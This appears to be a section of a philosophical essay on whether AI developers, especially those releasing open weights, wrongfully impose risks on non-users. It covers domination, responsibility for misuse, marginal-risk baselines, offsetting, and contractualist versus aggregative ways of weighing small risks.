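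Maheshwari and Nyholm's account explains why it is so disturbing when someone plays roulette with 100,000 revolvers. The extra guns lower B's chance of dying, but A alone still decides whether B runs that chance. The account explains the toaster case less well, since a neighbour doesn't control when A makes toast either. In response to a similar objection about driving and throwing frisbees in a park, they suggest that domination counts against these activities too, but that other considerations often outweigh it. Earlier in the article, however, they say that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. The weaker claim is easier to believe, but under it a developer could still argue that its model does enough good to outweigh the domination.

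They also concede that domination doesn't explain every wrongful risk. They use the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the idea, which he meant for relations between adults. It seems ill-suited to explaining why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping dog or smoke in a small flat with one's children. Many non-users are children, so the wrong done to a schoolgirl whom an image model endangers would need a different explanation.

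Where the account does apply, money is not enough. McCarthy thought that a guarantee of full compensation could make up for a risk, but Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people can take the money and still be at the mercy of whoever pays it. Maheshwari and Nyholm would give those exposed a say in the decision and a way to contest it afterwards, though they leave open how this would work.

### Deciding, benefiting and being exposed

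*Ethical Risk for AI*, by Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), distinguishes who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. Separating these three roles helps show who is at whose mercy. The paper adopts five possible arrangements of the roles from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. The Microsoft example below comes from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Arrangement | Decides | Benefits | Exposed | Example |
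|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | One person | The same person | The same person | A researcher tries out a model that could damage only her own files |
| Paternalist | Developer | User | User | A chatbot gives its user medical advice that may be wrong |
| Guarantor | Developer | User | Developer | Microsoft promises to pay customers' legal costs if its tools' output infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | Developer | Developer | Non-user | A company profits from a model that fraudsters use on strangers |
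| Adjudicatory | Regulator | Developer and users | Non-user | A public body decides whether a company may publish a model |

One release can involve several of these arrangements at once. Douglas and colleagues discuss driverless taxis, whose operator decides for its passengers and for everyone else on the road. The operator dominates the other road users, who can keep the taxis off their streets only by campaigning for a ban, but not the passengers, who chose to ride and to whom it is accountable. It also profits from a danger that falls on other people, which makes it more willing to take risks. A developer's users are in much the same position as the passengers, and non-users are in much the same position as the other road users.

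Douglas and colleagues think that the decision-maker's ethical responsibilities can stop dependence from turning into domination. A developer must reduce the risks it creates and account for how it has managed them. That seems too hopeful if nobody else can enforce these responsibilities. A developer that answers only to its own conscience is in the position of the kind master. Their other safeguard, the law, is more convincing. If a regulator decides whether a model can be released, non-users still depend on somebody else's judgement, but the regulator doesn't profit from the release, and in a democracy non-users have some influence over who runs it.

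### The case that openness spreads power

People who defend open weights also worry about unchecked power, but they think keeping models closed makes it worse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, warns of "digital feudalism". If only a few companies have the most capable models, everyone else has to rent from them. Customers can't inspect the model or adapt it freely, and unlike people who run a copy on their own machines, they have to trust the company to keep their data private and go on serving them.

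This is a powerful argument in republican terms, because a company that treats its customers well today still has the power to treat them badly. It also extends to people who never use the model. If a hospital relies on a hosted model to read scans, its patients depend on a company they have no dealings with. That company could raise its prices, alter the model or withdraw it. With open weights, the hospital could keep the version it had tested. Restricting open models also means that a few people decide for many others. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) mentions teams in Nairobi or São Paulo that can adapt open models for local farming or public health, and nobody would have asked those teams before closing the models to them.

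The commentary admits that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But it argues that others besides model developers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, and security firms can repair the flaws that attackers exploit. It recommends permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that a less burdensome measure could not reduce.

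Nobel and colleagues distinguish between democratising AI by giving more people access to it and democratising it by giving the public control over how companies develop and deploy it. Openness widens access. It can also help the public exercise control, because journalists and independent auditors can check a company's claims. But a few companies may still own the computing centres needed to run a free model at scale. And once the weights are out, each user has more freedom, but society is much less able to set and enforce rules.

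That distinction shows where the argument for openness falls short. A company that keeps a capable model to itself has power over everyone who needs the model, and publishing the weights reduces that power. But publishing them also gives everyone who downloads them power over the people they might attack with the model, without taking that power away from anyone else. Being free to download a voice-cloning model doesn't help a woman whom a fraudster is about to call using the same model. The two have equal access to it, but equality doesn't rule out domination. Maheshwari and Nyholm observe that two drunk drivers can each dominate the other although neither has more power. A copy is more useful to people who defend computer networks.

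Which arrangement leaves less unchecked power therefore depends on whether governments are better at controlling a few large companies or many people with copies. Governments know who the companies are, and could require them to undergo audits or to give customers notice before withdrawing a model. They can use the criminal law against downloaders, though it works badly when nobody can trace the culprit. But if governments don't regulate the companies, hosting every capable model would give those companies the power the commentary warns about.

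### When non-users could be heard

Neither hosting a model nor publishing its weights automatically gives non-users a say. A company can launch a hosted model without asking anyone, but people can object afterwards, and the company can still change or withdraw it. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained publicly. With open weights, objections can prevent publication only if they come before the upload. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to consult more in advance to give non-users the same influence. It could host the model first and publish the weights only after people have seen what the model does and had time to object.

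The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before a release and a written decision that considers known and foreseeable risks. Non-users would then have something specific to contest. But experts would evaluate the model and the developer would still decide whether to release it, so non-users would have a say only if someone answerable to them could delay or refuse the release. A regulator under an elected government comes closest to filling that role, at least for the people who elect that government.

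Even then, no single non-user could refuse. Anyone with the right hardware can download an open model, and people who want a model that one company won't publish can often find a substitute elsewhere, but a person who wants to avoid the effects of a released model has no such alternative. Even if her country bans the download and punishes violators, a fraudster abroad can still run the model and phone her.

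## Whether the developer or the misuser imposes the risk

Most of the philosophers' examples involve only one agent, such as the man who fires the revolver or the man who makes toast. When a fraudster downloads a voice-cloning model and uses it to phone a stranger, both he and the developer have acted, but only he meant any harm. If he alone imposed the risk on the stranger, she has no complaint against the developer.

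### The case that the developer imposes nothing

On one view, the fraudster imposes the risk on the woman he calls, because a model that nobody misuses can't hurt anyone. He knows what the model does and what his call will do to her. Nobody forces him to make it, and he could have used the same software to record audiobooks. This view also protects the freedom to publish. If people had to answer for whatever others did with their work, what they could publish would depend on how many readers were likely to misuse it. A chemist might have to withdraw a textbook because society had become more violent since it was written.

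Another argument assigns responsibility to whoever has control. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, compares open models with Drupal, the website software he founded. Anyone can copy Drupal and build a fraudulent site with it, but the site's owner controls the site and answers for it. The Drupal project isn't responsible merely because someone used its code. In the same way, a company that builds a product on an open model decides which data and tools the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it.

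The argument from control helps developers less than it seems to. Buytaert counts testing and the decision to release among the things a developer controls, and he accepts that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. A developer gives up control of the copies by publishing the model. A zookeeper who opens a cage can't excuse himself by saying that he no longer controls the tiger. Unlike a tiger, a fraudster is responsible for what he does, so the developer's defence has to rest on the fraudster's free choice.

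### Enabling as a way of imposing risk

The fraudster's free choice matters more for deciding who caused the harm than for deciding who imposed the risk. Suppose a locksmith posts online the key patterns for every house on a street, and a burglar uses one of them. Perhaps only the burglar robbed anyone. But posting the patterns made the residents less safe before any burglar decided to use them, and would have done so even if no burglar ever came.

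In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity define an action's prospect as its possible outcomes, together with how harmful and how probable each one is. An action that makes nobody's prospect worse imposes no risk. The probabilities are those supported by the evidence that the agent could reasonably be expected to have. This definition doesn't exclude harm that comes about through somebody else's choice, so it can apply to a developer whose model is misused. The developer can have good evidence that some people will misuse the model without knowing who they are, just as a locksmith has excellent evidence that burglars exist even if he can't name one.

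On this definition, textbook writers and knife makers impose risks too, but imposing a risk doesn't always wrong anyone. McCarthy would say that the chemist infringes many claims with ample justification, and Song would say that he infringes none unless somebody's risk is high. A wrongdoer's free choice may also reduce the blame on anyone who unknowingly helped him. But the developer still has to consider the risk to non-users, even though a criminal will be the one to act.

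### Bars, borrowed cars and gun makers

Courts can hold people liable for making it easier for someone else to cause harm. Under the American doctrine of negligent entrustment, a man who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk can be liable if the friend runs somebody over, even though the friend chose to drive. Buytaert mentions a similar rule for bars, which in many states can be liable if they serve a visibly intoxicated customer who later causes harm. A crime also generally doesn't excuse an earlier careless act if the risk of such a crime is what made the act careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk can't put all the blame on the thief who uses them.

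The bar and the man with the car each know something about the particular person they are dealing with, but makers of products for the general public usually don't. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care in marketing and distribution to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court thought the makers were too remote from the shootings, but left open that a maker might owe such a duty if it knew its distributors were regularly supplying traffickers.

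A developer that hosts its model is in some ways like the bar. It can read what customers ask for, and if it keeps serving someone who is plainly writing scripts to deceive pensioners, that person's free choice is a poor excuse for the developer. A developer that publishes weights is more like the gun maker, because it has no contact with the people who download them. Those people can also remove any markers that identify the model's output as machine-made. Tse and colleagues note that this makes it harder to trace a fake recording to its source.

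It would be odd, though, if a developer were less responsible because it chose a kind of release in which it couldn't see its customers. Courts limit liability partly because they worry about proof and endless lawsuits. Those are good reasons for a court to turn a victim away, but they don't show that she had no moral claim.

### When nobody means any harm

When a model malfunctions, the developer has no wrongdoer to blame. Suppose a software firm builds a pharmacy assistant on an open model, the assistant gets a dose wrong, and a pharmacist gives that dose to a patient who has never used a language model. The firm and the pharmacist acted between the release and the harm, but neither chose the harm, and they may have relied on what the developer told them about the model. The less they could have known about the flaw, the less their part in the accident reduces the developer's responsibility.

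The firm may be mainly responsible if the developer had warned that the model was unfit for medical use. Buytaert gives the example of a model that generates a database command, which can run only if the permissions other people have set up allow it. But he thinks a project is responsible for flaws in its own code. When someone reports a security flaw in Drupal, its security team keeps the report private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade.

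The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observes in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that unintended security flaws are easier to prevent than deliberate misuse, because whoever deploys the model doesn't want the flaws. A developer therefore has less excuse for an avoidable malfunction than for a crime it could hardly have stopped. But Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models to do harm.

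### What one more model adds

A developer may accept that enabling a crime imposes a risk but reply that others had already enabled it. This reply depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible.

NTIA used the idea to decide whether open models needed rules of their own. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

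- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed.
- The risk is greater than that from smaller AI models or from other technology, such as search engines.
- The risk comes on top of whatever risk already-published weights pose.

NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It added that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. Bengio and colleagues likewise present marginal risk as one way to assess open releases, but warn that it is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up over successive releases.

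Suppose that a fraudster using existing tools succeeds in 2% of his attempts, and that with a new model he would succeed in 3%. The release adds

3% − 2% = 1 percentage point.

If fraudsters make 10,000 attempts, the number of successes rises from 200 to 300. This is a 50% increase, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

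The one-point increase in the success rate covers only the model's effect on people who would have attempted fraud anyway. If the model also makes fraud so easy that attempts double to 20,000, a 3% success rate gives 600 successes, and the release adds 400 victims instead of 100.

The margin also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Companies use several baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The table applies four of them to the same fraudster, with invented figures.

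| Baseline | Success rate without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| A person without modern AI | 0.5% | 2.5 points |
| The developer's own previous model | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| The best tools already available | 2% | 1 point |
| A competitor's model, due next month | 3% | 0 points |

A developer that chooses its baseline after seeing the test results can therefore get almost any answer it wants. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar standard in European transport, which requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That works well enough for railway signals, where the new system usually replaces the old one, but a newly published model adds to the models already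 available.

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with both open and closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little after publication. But a closed model is a lenient baseline for an open one, because publishing weights with the same dangerous ability makes permanent a risk that somebody could still reduce.

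### Two people hand over a knife

Suppose a man says he is going to attack his neighbour and needs a knife. Two acquaintances, acting independently, each hand him one at the same moment. The knives are identical, and either would be enough. Neither acquaintance makes a difference, because the man would be just as well armed with only the other's knife.

It is much more plausible that both acquaintances infringed the neighbour's claim than that neither did. If a margin of zero showed that no claim had been infringed, each could clear himself by pointing to the other, although they are the only people who armed her attacker. She would have had a claim against a single supplier but lost it because a second one joined in.

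Suppose the second acquaintance arrives an hour later, when the man already has his knife. The acquaintance can no longer keep him unarmed, and a second knife barely increases the danger to the neighbour. It still seems wrong to hand a knife to someone who has announced an attack. But the second acquaintance wrongs the neighbour less than the first did, and a smaller good could justify supplying the knife. A shop can easily justify selling a kitchen knife to a stranger who probably owns several, because it has had no such warning and most of its customers want to cook.

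The size of the margin therefore affects how much difference an infringement makes and how much is needed to justify it, but it doesn't determine whether there was an infringement. In the fraud example, the developer has to justify at least the extra percentage point. Other people's tools already gave the fraudster a 2% chance, but that doesn't show that the developer may do whatever those people did.

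### Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

A developer may also appeal to models that don't exist yet. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies any firm's expectation that its competitors may carry on regardless as an obstacle to this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

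Barry and Cullity (2021) discuss a case with the same structure in an article on offsetting greenhouse gas emissions. A motorboat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, which can be expected to cause one extra death from cancer downstream. Ned is about to take his boat out when his neighbour, A, pays him to stay at home and then goes boating himself. The river ends up with as much toxin as if A had done nothing, yet A's trip seems impermissible. Barry and Cullity conclude that one should also compare the result of A's conduct with what would happen if neither man polluted the river. On that comparison, A has imposed a risk of one expected death.

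Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees that A acts wrongly but gives a different reason. A uses Ned's wrongful plan to gain a permission he would otherwise lack, purely for his own enjoyment. Berkey's principle is that one person's wrongful intentions shouldn't make it easier or less burdensome for others to impose risks permissibly. He says the same of wrongs already committed, so his principle covers both a competitor's expected model and one that anybody can download today. A developer is in a worse position than A, because A kept Ned's boat off the river, while the developer's release may not stop the competitor's.

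The principle does not apply if the other releases were permissible. If earlier models did enough good to justify the risks they imposed, a later developer can point out that its own model adds little risk without taking advantage of anyone's wrongdoing.

Replaceability is also a better argument against a law than in defence of a developer. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move access to another country. This is sensible, because a ban that protects nobody still has drawbacks. But an act can wrong someone even if banning it would be pointless.

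Some companies nevertheless apply the argument to their own conduct. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a few safety policies let a company reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's policy lets the company use a comparison with competitors to justify deployment. If the competitor's safeguards are so weak that its release was wrong, Berkey's principle rules this out, since the company would be allowed to do less to guard against a risk it imposes because somebody else behaved badly.

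The online post *marginal risk is bs* attacks such reasoning with the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that other laboratories are just as careless would hardly make that acceptable. In the discussion of the post, one commenter suggests that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no less than a third to a tenth of the total. Another disputes this by imagining three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

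1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

Without one of the developers, it would be

1 − 0.2² = 96%.

Each developer could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although any of them would probably cause a disaster by itself.

### Setting protection against risk

A release can protect non-users as well as endanger them. NTIA counts cyber defence and safety research among the benefits of open weights. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool for finding software flaws, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. They add that similar tools can help attackers, and that one study suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

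A developer who wants credit for this protection can't also deny responsibility for the misuse. If the developer imposed no risk because the fraudster freely chose to misuse the model, then the developer also protected nobody, because a bank freely chose to use the model against fraud.

Suppose both count. Barry and Cullity compare two more boaters, Meg and Greg, who release the same amount of toxin into the same river. Meg uses a machine to remove an equal amount from that river, while Greg uses his in a different river. Meg leaves everyone's prospects unchanged. Greg makes things worse for people on the first river and better for people on the second, and it isn't clear how helping the second group could justify the risk to the first.

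Most developers are closer to Greg. Suppose a release raises everyone's chance of falling for a cloned voice from 2% to 3%. A large bank then uses the model to screen calls and payments, which lowers its customers' risk to 1%, but a small bank can't afford to do the same. If the two banks have equally many customers, the average risk is still 2%, but each customer of the small bank is one point worse off. The release has imposed no net risk of fraud on the large bank's customers. The small bank's customers can still complain, and the lower risk to the other customers doesn't answer their complaint.

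A benefit to one non-user offsets a risk to another only when, on the evidence available beforehand, both face the harm and the protection on similar terms. Barry and Cullity illustrate this with a lottery, drawn from a bag, in which one person will suffer a harm. Shaking the bag before the draw probably changes who suffers, but it makes nobody's prospects worse. A release could be like that if nobody could tell in advance which non-users it would protect and which it would hurt. But developers can often tell. Hospitals without security staff will be slow to benefit from better defensive tools, and a model that undresses women in photographs offers its victims no protection. A developer can't avoid this problem by not looking for the evidence, because the test includes whatever the developer could reasonably be expected to know.

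Delay also matters. Barry and Cullity assume that greenhouse gases would otherwise stay in the air for over a thousand years, and calculate that if a person's offsetting takes effect a year after her emissions, only about a thousandth of the expected harm remains. Software becomes outdated much faster, so a delay of the same length can leave a larger share of the harm. If attackers can use a model from the first day and a hospital takes six months to repair the flaws it reveals, the hospital is exposed for a quarter of the first two years.

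Protection that the developer already owed doesn't offset the risks of a release either. In another of the boating cases, the people downstream pay A to remove 100 units of toxin. He does, then puts 100 units back by going boating. The cleaning can't excuse the trip, because he had already agreed to do the cleaning. Similarly, a developer that sells a hospital a security service can't use that work to offset the risks of its next release.

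A developer may deserve some credit for preventing a competitor's risk. In Berkey's last example, a river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and A and Ned each plan a boating trip that would add 100 more. A could spend $100 to remove 100 units, leaving 1,100 after both trips. Or he could spend $50 to keep Ned at home and $50 to remove 50 units, leaving 1,050. Berkey thinks A should choose the second option because it is better for the people downstream, but that A must still spend at least the $100 it would cost to remove all his own toxin. By analogy, a developer could take some credit for drawing users away from a more dangerous model, as long as it didn't use this as a reason to spend less on its own safeguards.

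Protection that doesn't offset a risk may still outweigh it. On McCarthy's view, the developer might be justified in infringing the claims of the small bank's customers if other people benefited enough. But protection that defenders could have got from a hosted version, or from access before publication, wouldn't count in favour of publishing the weights.

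## How to add up small risks across people and releases

Whoever imposes the risk of a release, it can fall on so many people that each one's share looks negligible. Suppose a release is certain to kill 1,000 people, who could be any of the 8 billion alive. The risk to each person is

1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000,000.

A rule that no release may give anyone more than a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of death would allow this release. Across 8 billion people, the rule would permit up to 8,000 expected deaths per release.

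The rule looks reasonable from each person's point of view. For someone with forty years left, a 1-in-8,000,000 chance of death shortens expected life by about 2.6 minutes, and many people would accept that for a small convenience. But the developer knows that 1,000 people will die. Both descriptions are accurate, and philosophers disagree about which one the developer must address when justifying the release.

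### One risk to each person, three kinds of disaster

Now hold each person's risk at 1 in 1,000,000. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000,

whether or not the individual risks are independent. What could actually happen is another matter. The first column of the table supposes independent risks, as when a model now and then causes a pharmacist somewhere to give a wrong dose. The second supposes that everyone lives in one of 8,000 cities of a million people, and that each city has its own 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an attack that kills all its inhabitants. The third supposes a single catastrophe that kills everybody or nobody.

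| | Independent risks | City by city | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | About 0.8% | 0.0001% |
| Deaths if anyone dies | About 8,000 | Usually 1 million | 8 billion |

If the risks are independent, the death toll would almost certainly fall between 7,600 and 8,400. If they come from a shared catastrophe, 8,000 is only an average, and no possible outcome is close to it. The three columns would all pass or all fail a limit on individual risk, and the same is true of a limit on expected deaths. A limit on group risk could allow some and rule out others, and regulators of some other hazards use one.

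It isn't obvious which column is worst. In the first, thousands of people are sure to die, but the survivors can compensate families, repair the model and learn from the mistake. In the third, very probably nobody is hurt, but if the worst happens, nobody is left to do any of this. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Counting them would raise the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Häggström now thinks it is impractical and unnecessary to bring future generations into the argument, since the people alive today are reason enough to avoid killing everyone.

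### Discounting each person's complaint

Contractualists refuse to add up people's losses at all. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes T. M. Scanlon's well-known version, in which an act is right if and only if it is permitted by some principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf. If we can either cure Ann of a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we must cure Ann, because no one else would lose nearly as much. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) mentions one reason for refusing to add up the headaches, which is that no single person suffers them all.

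A theory that compares individual complaints needs a way to measure the strength of a complaint about a risk. One proposal, from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015), is to take the complaint a person would have if the harm were certain and discount it by the improbability of the harm. Philosophers call this *ex ante* contractualism, because it assesses complaints before anyone knows who will suffer.

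Frick's main example, which Rüger retells, is a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

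Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead one to expect 1,000 deaths. Frick nevertheless prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. His argument starts from a single child. On a scale where full health is worth 10 and death 0, suppose that life with a paralysed leg is worth 8. The two vaccines then have these expected values for her:

Vaccine 1: 8

Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Anyone who cared only about this child would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true for every other child, so afterwards we could honestly tell each of them, or their parents, that we acted in that child's interest. Rüger finds the argument tempting, but he thinks contractualists should reject it.

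The argument carries over to a release only if the release is in each non-user's interest too. A model that gave everyone a 1-in-8,000,000 chance of death and a larger chance of avoiding death, say through better medicines, might qualify. Most releases don't distribute their benefits so evenly. When one group gains and another bears the risk, the ex ante contractualist has to compare complaints across the groups, and the comparison strongly favours release. A non-user's complaint, on the scale above, is

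10 × 1/8,000,000 = 0.00000125.

A user who would be worse off by a thousandth of a point without the model has a complaint 800 times as strong. The number of users doesn't matter, because only the strongest single complaint counts. One person's mild convenience could therefore outweigh 1,000 deaths that are certain to happen, as long as nobody knows who will die. Rüger briefly discusses a pluralistic version of contractualism that admits other considerations, but those considerations would have to decide this case almost by themselves.

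### Victims nobody has identified

Frick's view gives great weight to whether the victims are identifiable in advance. Rüger thinks this is a mistake, and imagines a variant of Vaccine 3 in which a genetic test has found 1,000 children whom the vaccine won't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the list. The same children are still doomed. Yet as far as anyone knows, each child now has only a 0.1% chance of being among them, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine that it forbade while the list existed.

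In a grislier case, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them thinner than the rest. We must let him shoot either at the thin box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualism requires us to save her, because she would lose 10 points and each of the others only half a point. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has the following prospects:

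Shoot at the thin box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

Shoot at the others: 25/26 × 9.5 + 1/26 × 10 ≈ 9.52.

Shooting at the thin box is now in everyone's interest ex ante, so Frick's view requires it. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make such a difference. He also argues that the ex ante view covertly adds up losses across people, which contractualism was supposed to avoid. Multiplying the two expected losses by 26 gives totals across the hostages, and the unlucky hostage's loss of 10 points is less than the others' combined loss of 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. Fried (2015) reaches a similar verdict in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, where many contractualist principles seem to her to be disguised aggregation.

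A developer could exploit the difference between known and unknown victims. Suppose its model can find a flaw that will let attackers shut down one hospital out of 26, and an inexpensive scan would reveal which one. Each patient has only a weak complaint until the scan gives the patients of one hospital a complaint strong enough to block the release, so the developer may prefer not to scan. Frick partly answers this problem, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would require spending more than one can justifiably be expected to spend. But the main reason to scan is surely that the developer could then warn the hospital, and its patients would want that warning however strong their complaints turned out to be.

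*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of risk relative to the evidence. Losing the list of doomed children would then make no difference, because their genes had already settled their fate, and the hospital with the flaw would be in danger whether or not anyone had scanned it. But if a fraudster's future choices are also already settled, every complaint has either full strength or none, and there is nothing left to discount. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level. Even if they do, a developer would have trouble using them, because it has only its evidence to go on.

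According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualism can't explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. It discounts each person's complaint by how unlikely the harm was beforehand, so someone who dies had the same tiny complaint as everyone who lived, and her complaint is still discounted after her death.

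### Looking to those who will be harmed

*Ex post* contractualists look instead at the outcome. With Vaccine 2, at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child will have a far stronger complaint than anyone who loses the use of a leg, so they choose Vaccine 1. By the same reasoning, a release that will certainly kill somebody is wrong if the most anyone else would lose without it is a convenience. It might be permissible if some patients would die without the model, because their complaints would be just as strong. Curran notes that even opponents of aggregation can favour saving the greater number when the harms are equal.

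Ex post contractualism prohibits the release that kills 1,000 people, but it would also prohibit much else. Car sales and large building projects lead to deaths too. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view as viable, while granting that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities that most people think permissible.

Ex post contractualists can soften the view by discounting the complaint by the probability that *somebody* suffers the harm. Curran gives the example of a flight path over a small island, where there is a slight chance that a plane will crash and kill an islander. The discount allows the flights to go ahead, whereas without it that possible death would outweigh every passenger's wish to save time.

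However, the discount has the odd effect of weakening the strongest complaint as the risks become more correlated. With independent risks, somebody's death is practically certain, so the strongest complaint has nearly full force. If the risk falls city by city, the complaint has 0.8% of that force. For the shared catastrophe, it has only a millionth, the same as on the ex ante view. The discounted ex post view therefore implies that the scattered deaths are wrong and that a gamble with everyone's life is the least objectionable of the three cases in the table. A developer could weaken the complaint against its model by arranging for all the failures to happen at once.

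Curran draws attention to something similar in a case about aid. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten patients, or he can fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million inhabitants of a country. The expected number of lives it saves is

100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 50.

But each inhabitant's chance of death would fall by only one in two million. Since they would all die together, the chance that any of them dies would fall by the same amount. On either view, the patients' claims are overwhelmingly stronger. Curran uses cases like this to argue against longtermists, who think we have compelling reasons to put the far future first. The aim is not to defend anyone who endangers others. A duty not to create a catastrophe may well be stricter than a duty to prevent one, but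 it would have to be enormously stricter to make up for discounting at one in a million.

Some philosophers think contractualists can give more weight to numbers. In a talk on whether to cure people who are ill or vaccinate people who may become ill, the philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that contractualist reasoning requires vaccination when it can be expected to save more lives. He is answering the charge that contractualists must cure the sick even then. He thinks it is harder to explain why curing seems preferable when the numbers are equal, and he does so by appealing to a broader ideal of how people ought to relate to one another. If he is right, contractualists can't ignore the people a release will kill just because nobody can name them.

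In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) rejects the most popular versions of both the ex ante and ex post views. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that a great many people suffer serious harm, even if a few people will then certainly suffer the same harm. He thinks the ex ante view gives implausible priority to identified victims and the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

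### Expected totals and tiny probabilities

The obvious alternative is to add up the expected harms. Someone who counts expected deaths will condemn a release that kills 1,000 people for the sake of convenience, and will prefer McCarthy's pond to his river, whether or not the victims can be identified. The drawback is that small harms to enough people can then outweigh a death. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, asks whether there is any number of people we should save from paralysis rather than save one person from death, and then asks the same about migraines. Many people say yes for paralysis and no for migraines.

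Risk makes the second answer difficult to keep. Suppose all 8 billion people are about to have a migraine, and a pill would prevent it at a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Most of them would gladly take the pill, and it seems kind to hand it out. But eight people can be expected to die, and the only thing to set against their deaths is a very large number of migraines. Whoever thinks that no number of migraines can outweigh a death must either withhold the pill from people who would want it or explain why risk changes the sum. (Consent could explain it for people who choose the pill. It couldn't for non-users, whom nobody asks.)

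Adding works best when the risks are independent, because the expected number of deaths is then close to the actual number. It is less reliable for a single catastrophe that would kill everyone. A one-in-a-million risk of such a catastrophe has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Häggström thinks that toll deserves very serious weight, but he won't declare the risk impermissible on that basis alone. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss reminds him of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward should decide how one lives. Some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could one day exist are so large that even a 10^−30 chance of extinction would amount to trillions of expected deaths. Taking such figures literally would make it hard to justify even crossing a street.

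Developers can use the same calculation to justify a release. If a release had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and 10^16 future lives depended on humanity surviving, the expected number of lives saved would be 10 million. That would far exceed any realistic toll from fraud or cyberattacks, and nobody could check whether the one-in-a-billion estimate was right.

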